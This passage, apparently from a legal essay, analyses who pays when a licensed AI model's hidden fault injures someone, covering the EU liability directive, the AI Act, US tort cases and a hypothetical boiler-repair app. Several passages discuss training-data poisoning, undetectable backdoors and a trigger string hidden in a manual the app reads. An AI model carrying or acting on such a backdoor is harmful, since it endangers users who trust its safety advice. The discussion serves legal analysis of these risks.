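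The terms also restrict testing. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to reverse engineer their services. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also forbids bypassing safety measures, as did an April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. Ordinary acceptance tests and paired prompts are unlikely to breach these terms. But a developer that tries to break the model's safeguards, to find out whether its product would survive an attack, could be breaching its contract, so it should get written permission first. A developer with the weights can run such tests in private, though under a licence like Meta's it bears nearly all the risk from faults it misses.

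### European product liability

Contracts between suppliers and developers don't bind the people their products injure. In the EU, those people can rely on the new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. Member states must write the new directive into national law by the same date. If a country is late, injured people there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

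Liability under the directive is strict, which means the injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. Software, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet, now counts as a product. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover a company's own business losses.

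Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. A base model inside a product would probably count as a component, although courts have yet to test this. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and neither can avoid this liability by contract. If the supplier is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative can be liable too. A developer that imports a foreign model may be the only company its customers can realistically sue.

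The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the software's author, is liable for the software's defects. It is unclear how many open-weight models qualify for this exemption. Giving away weights to attract customers to a paid service looks fairly commercial. Some licences may also be too restrictive to count as open source. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, for example, companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission.

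Proving that a model is defective could be very difficult for an ordinary person, so the directive helps claimants. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

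A company can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is what anyone could have known, so it doesn't matter that a particular supplier never looked. If the company still controls the product after selling it, for example through software updates, the test covers that period too. A supplier that hosts a model would therefore have to keep up with new scanners.

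This defence could be important for backdoors, because a supplier might cite the proofs that some of them are undetectable. A claimant could reply that it is now well known that models can contain backdoors, even if nobody can find a particular one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar view in a 1995 decision about a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. It refused the defence because the danger was well known, even though the bottler might not have been able to detect that crack. Other courts may not treat software the same way. Member states can also remove the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive.

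A company that has paid the injured person can seek a contribution from the others under national law. The directive expressly lets a very small or small software supplier agree with the manufacturer that it won't have to contribute. It has no such rule for large suppliers, so their 12-month limits are open to challenge.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, doesn't give injured people a right to compensation, but since August 2025 Article 53 has required suppliers of new general-purpose models to give developers documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limits. The Commission gained the power to fine suppliers for breaches in August 2026.

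Annex XII lists the minimum contents of the documentation, including the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats and licence, along with the type and origin of the training data and how the supplier prepared it. The list doesn't include test results or known failures, so a developer isn't specifically entitled to a list of faults like the one Arm publishes for a core. Suppliers of open-source models don't have to provide this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

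Article 25 requires more for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The company responsible for the system and the supplier of any AI component must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the company needs to comply. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A developer that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider.

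The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A developer should check the timetable in force before relying on Article 25 in a negotiation.

A developer that changes a model enough can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to use more than 10²⁴ on its own training. Most fine-tuning uses far less. A developer that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, so the Act doesn't hold it responsible for training data it never saw.

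These duties can still matter after an accident. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. It is uncertain whether a lack of the documentation required by Article 53 of the AI Act would count as such a failure.

### Liability in the United States

Product liability in the US is mostly state law, and much of it comes from cases about faulty parts. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a car's wooden wheel collapsed and injured the driver. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but New York's highest court held Buick liable because a reasonable inspection would have found the weak wood. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), the California Supreme Court went further and held that the maker of a finished product can't escape strict liability by tracing the defect to a supplier's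 part.

The supplier can be liable as well. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which many courts follow, the seller of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the seller took a substantial part in building it into the product and this made the product defective. A supplier that sells a sound, general-purpose part and has no role in the product's design is usually not liable.

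Whether AI software counts as a product is less clear. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been using the company's chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also let her pursue Google as a component maker, because she alleged that Google had contributed to the underlying model. The ruling is a weak precedent because it decided only that the allegations could support a claim, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. But it shows that a model's supplier can't assume a court will dismiss the claims against it early.

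California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to both suppliers and downstream developers. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the AI didn't cause it, or that somebody else was at fault. A developer can therefore blame its supplier for a fault in the licensed model.

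### The case for making the supplier pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For an inherited fault, that is often the supplier, because it has the training records and can protect every customer with one correction.

Suppose 1,000 developers build on the same model, and a hidden fault will cost each of them $20,000 on average. Each could find it by spending $50,000 on tests, and the supplier could find and fix it for $2 million. No developer would spend $50,000 to save $20,000, so if developers bear the loss, the fault stays and costs $20 million in total. If the supplier bears the loss, it has good reason to spend the $2 million.

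A supplier may not know what its model will be used for, and the harm a fault does depends on the use. An invented citation is a nuisance in a school essay but a serious problem in a court filing. Making the supplier pay for harm in every use would also encourage developers to be careless, since they wouldn't pay for the accidents themselves. And a supplier that gives away its weights can't raise the price to cover the risk, so it might stop publishing them, depriving developers of their best chance to inspect the model.

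The argument from prevention is much weaker when the supplier could not have known about the fault. Suppose strangers had slipped 250 poisoned documents into the training data of a supplier that filtered it as well as anyone could. Liability could not have prevented that fault, though it might still push the supplier to pay for better filters. The supplier could also spread the cost of a $400,000 injury across the 1,000 developers, at $400 each. These are decent reasons to make the supplier contribute, but they are closer to reasons for buying insurance than to reasons for blaming the supplier.

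### The case for making the developer pay

The developer decided what the product would do, which files it could open and whether a person would check its work, and it profits from those decisions. In some cases it can prevent harm without knowing about the fault. A $500 limit on unapproved refunds works just as well against a backdoor as against an accidental weakness, such as the natural Trojans that scanners can flag as sabotage.

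A developer that did not know about the fault has less of an excuse than a supplier that did not know, because the developer could have limited the damage even if neither could have found the fault. This argument fails when the harm comes from advice that the product is supposed to give, since a developer that tested sensibly may have had no better chance than the supplier of preventing the injury.

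It also seems unfair to hold a developer responsible for failing to look for a fault when its contract stopped it from looking. Many developers are small, and if one goes bankrupt after a serious accident, a rule that makes only the developer pay leaves the injured person with nothing.

### The case for shared liability

The remaining option is to let the injured person claim from either company and let the companies divide the cost afterwards. The EU does this for defective components, and many US states reach a similar result. The injured person doesn't have to work out which company's training caused the fault, which experts may be unable to determine. If one company is bankrupt, the other bears the loss instead of the injured person.

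Critics can fairly object that the second step often won't happen. If the contract limits the supplier's contribution to 12 months' fees, or makes the developer indemnify the supplier, the developer pays most of the bill even when a court holds both companies liable. The supplier then has less reason to look for hidden faults, and giving it that reason was the main argument for making it share liability. Shared liability can also be expensive, because the companies may spend years arguing over a model that neither fully understands.

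Shared liability still compensates the injured person when the supplier could not have known about the fault, provided the law doesn't excuse both companies. Each company's share can depend on what it could have done. A supplier that filtered its data carefully might pay a small share, while one that knew about a fault and didn't disclose it might pay nearly everything.

This seems the best option, but it depends on better contracts than the standard ones. A developer with some bargaining power should ask for a higher limit on injury claims, and no limit on losses from faults the supplier knowingly concealed. It should also ask for permission to test safeguards, and for the supplier to keep a copy of each retired version for experts to examine after an accident. Suppliers will resist unlimited liability, but an honest supplier gives up little by accepting it only for faults it conceals.

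### An injury caused by a hidden behaviour

Suppose a small European company sells an app that guides people through household repairs. The app uses a hosted model, which the company has lightly fine-tuned and uses on terms like OpenAI's from May 2025. When a user mentions one brand of boiler, the model leaves out the instruction to switch off the power. In February 2027, a customer who bought the app that month follows its advice, gets a severe electric shock and loses €400,000 in earnings and medical costs. The company had paid the model's supplier €60,000 in the previous 12 months.

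Under the contract, the company would first have to show that the model didn't match its documentation. The documentation probably doesn't promise complete instructions for repairing boilers, so there may be no breach. Even if there is, the supplier owes at most €60,000 and will argue that compensation paid to a customer is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes. The supplier's indemnity doesn't apply, because nobody is claiming infringement.

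The customer can sue both companies under the Product Liability Directive. The companies might reply that the app supplied information, which isn't a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a health column didn't make a newspaper a defective product by telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. But *Krone* applied the old directive to a printed article. An app that generates repair instructions is software, and leaving out a basic safety step looks like a defect in how it works, so the customer has a good but not certain argument.

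The court could then order the companies to disclose their tests, logs and training records. Experts would want to test the model from before fine-tuning with the same question. If that model also left out the instruction, the supplier would find it hard to blame the company's training or design. If the supplier had retired that version and kept no copy, the experts would have to rely on whatever answers the company had saved.

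Suppose the customer recovers the full €400,000 from the company, and the court holds the supplier responsible for three quarters of it. The company would be entitled to €300,000 from the supplier, but if the contractual limit holds, it gets only €60,000 and bears the other €340,000. If the customer sues the supplier instead, the limit doesn't protect the supplier from the customer. But the supplier could try to recover the entire €400,000 from the company under the indemnity, because the claim relates to the company's application. A court might refuse to enforce the indemnity when the supplier's own model was defective, but a small company can't count on that.

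The AI Act would matter less here. A repair app is probably not high-risk, so Article 25 would not require a written agreement. Light fine-tuning would not make the company the provider of a new model either. The supplier's Annex XII documents could still show where the training data came from, and perhaps that the boiler's maker had supplied some of it.

If the accident had happened in California, the customer would again sue both companies. Under *Vandermark*, the app's maker could not escape strict liability by blaming the model, if the court accepted that the app was a product. The supplier would argue that it had sold a sound general-purpose part for somebody else to use. The customer could reply that a model that drops a safety step when it reads a brand name is defective in any product. AB 316 would prevent either company from arguing that the AI had acted autonomously.

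The customer could also claim negligence, and then the company's tests would matter. If its product had passed a test of 3,000 random requests that did not mention this brand, the company could show that it took some care. But a paired test with the names of the 50 most common boilers would have cost very little and would probably have exposed the fault. For the same reason, neither company could easily persuade a European court that the defect had been impossible to discover.

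The outcome could change if the trigger were a secret string. Suppose an attacker had planted the backdoor through the supplier's training data and later hidden the string in a boiler manual that the app reads. In an EU country that allows the defence, both companies could argue that nobody could have found the defect, and if the court agreed, the customer would get nothing from them under the directive. In California, the customer could argue that the backdoor was a manufacturing defect, because it made the model differ from what its supplier intended. Liability for manufacturing defects doesn't depend on how careful the maker was, so the customer might still win.
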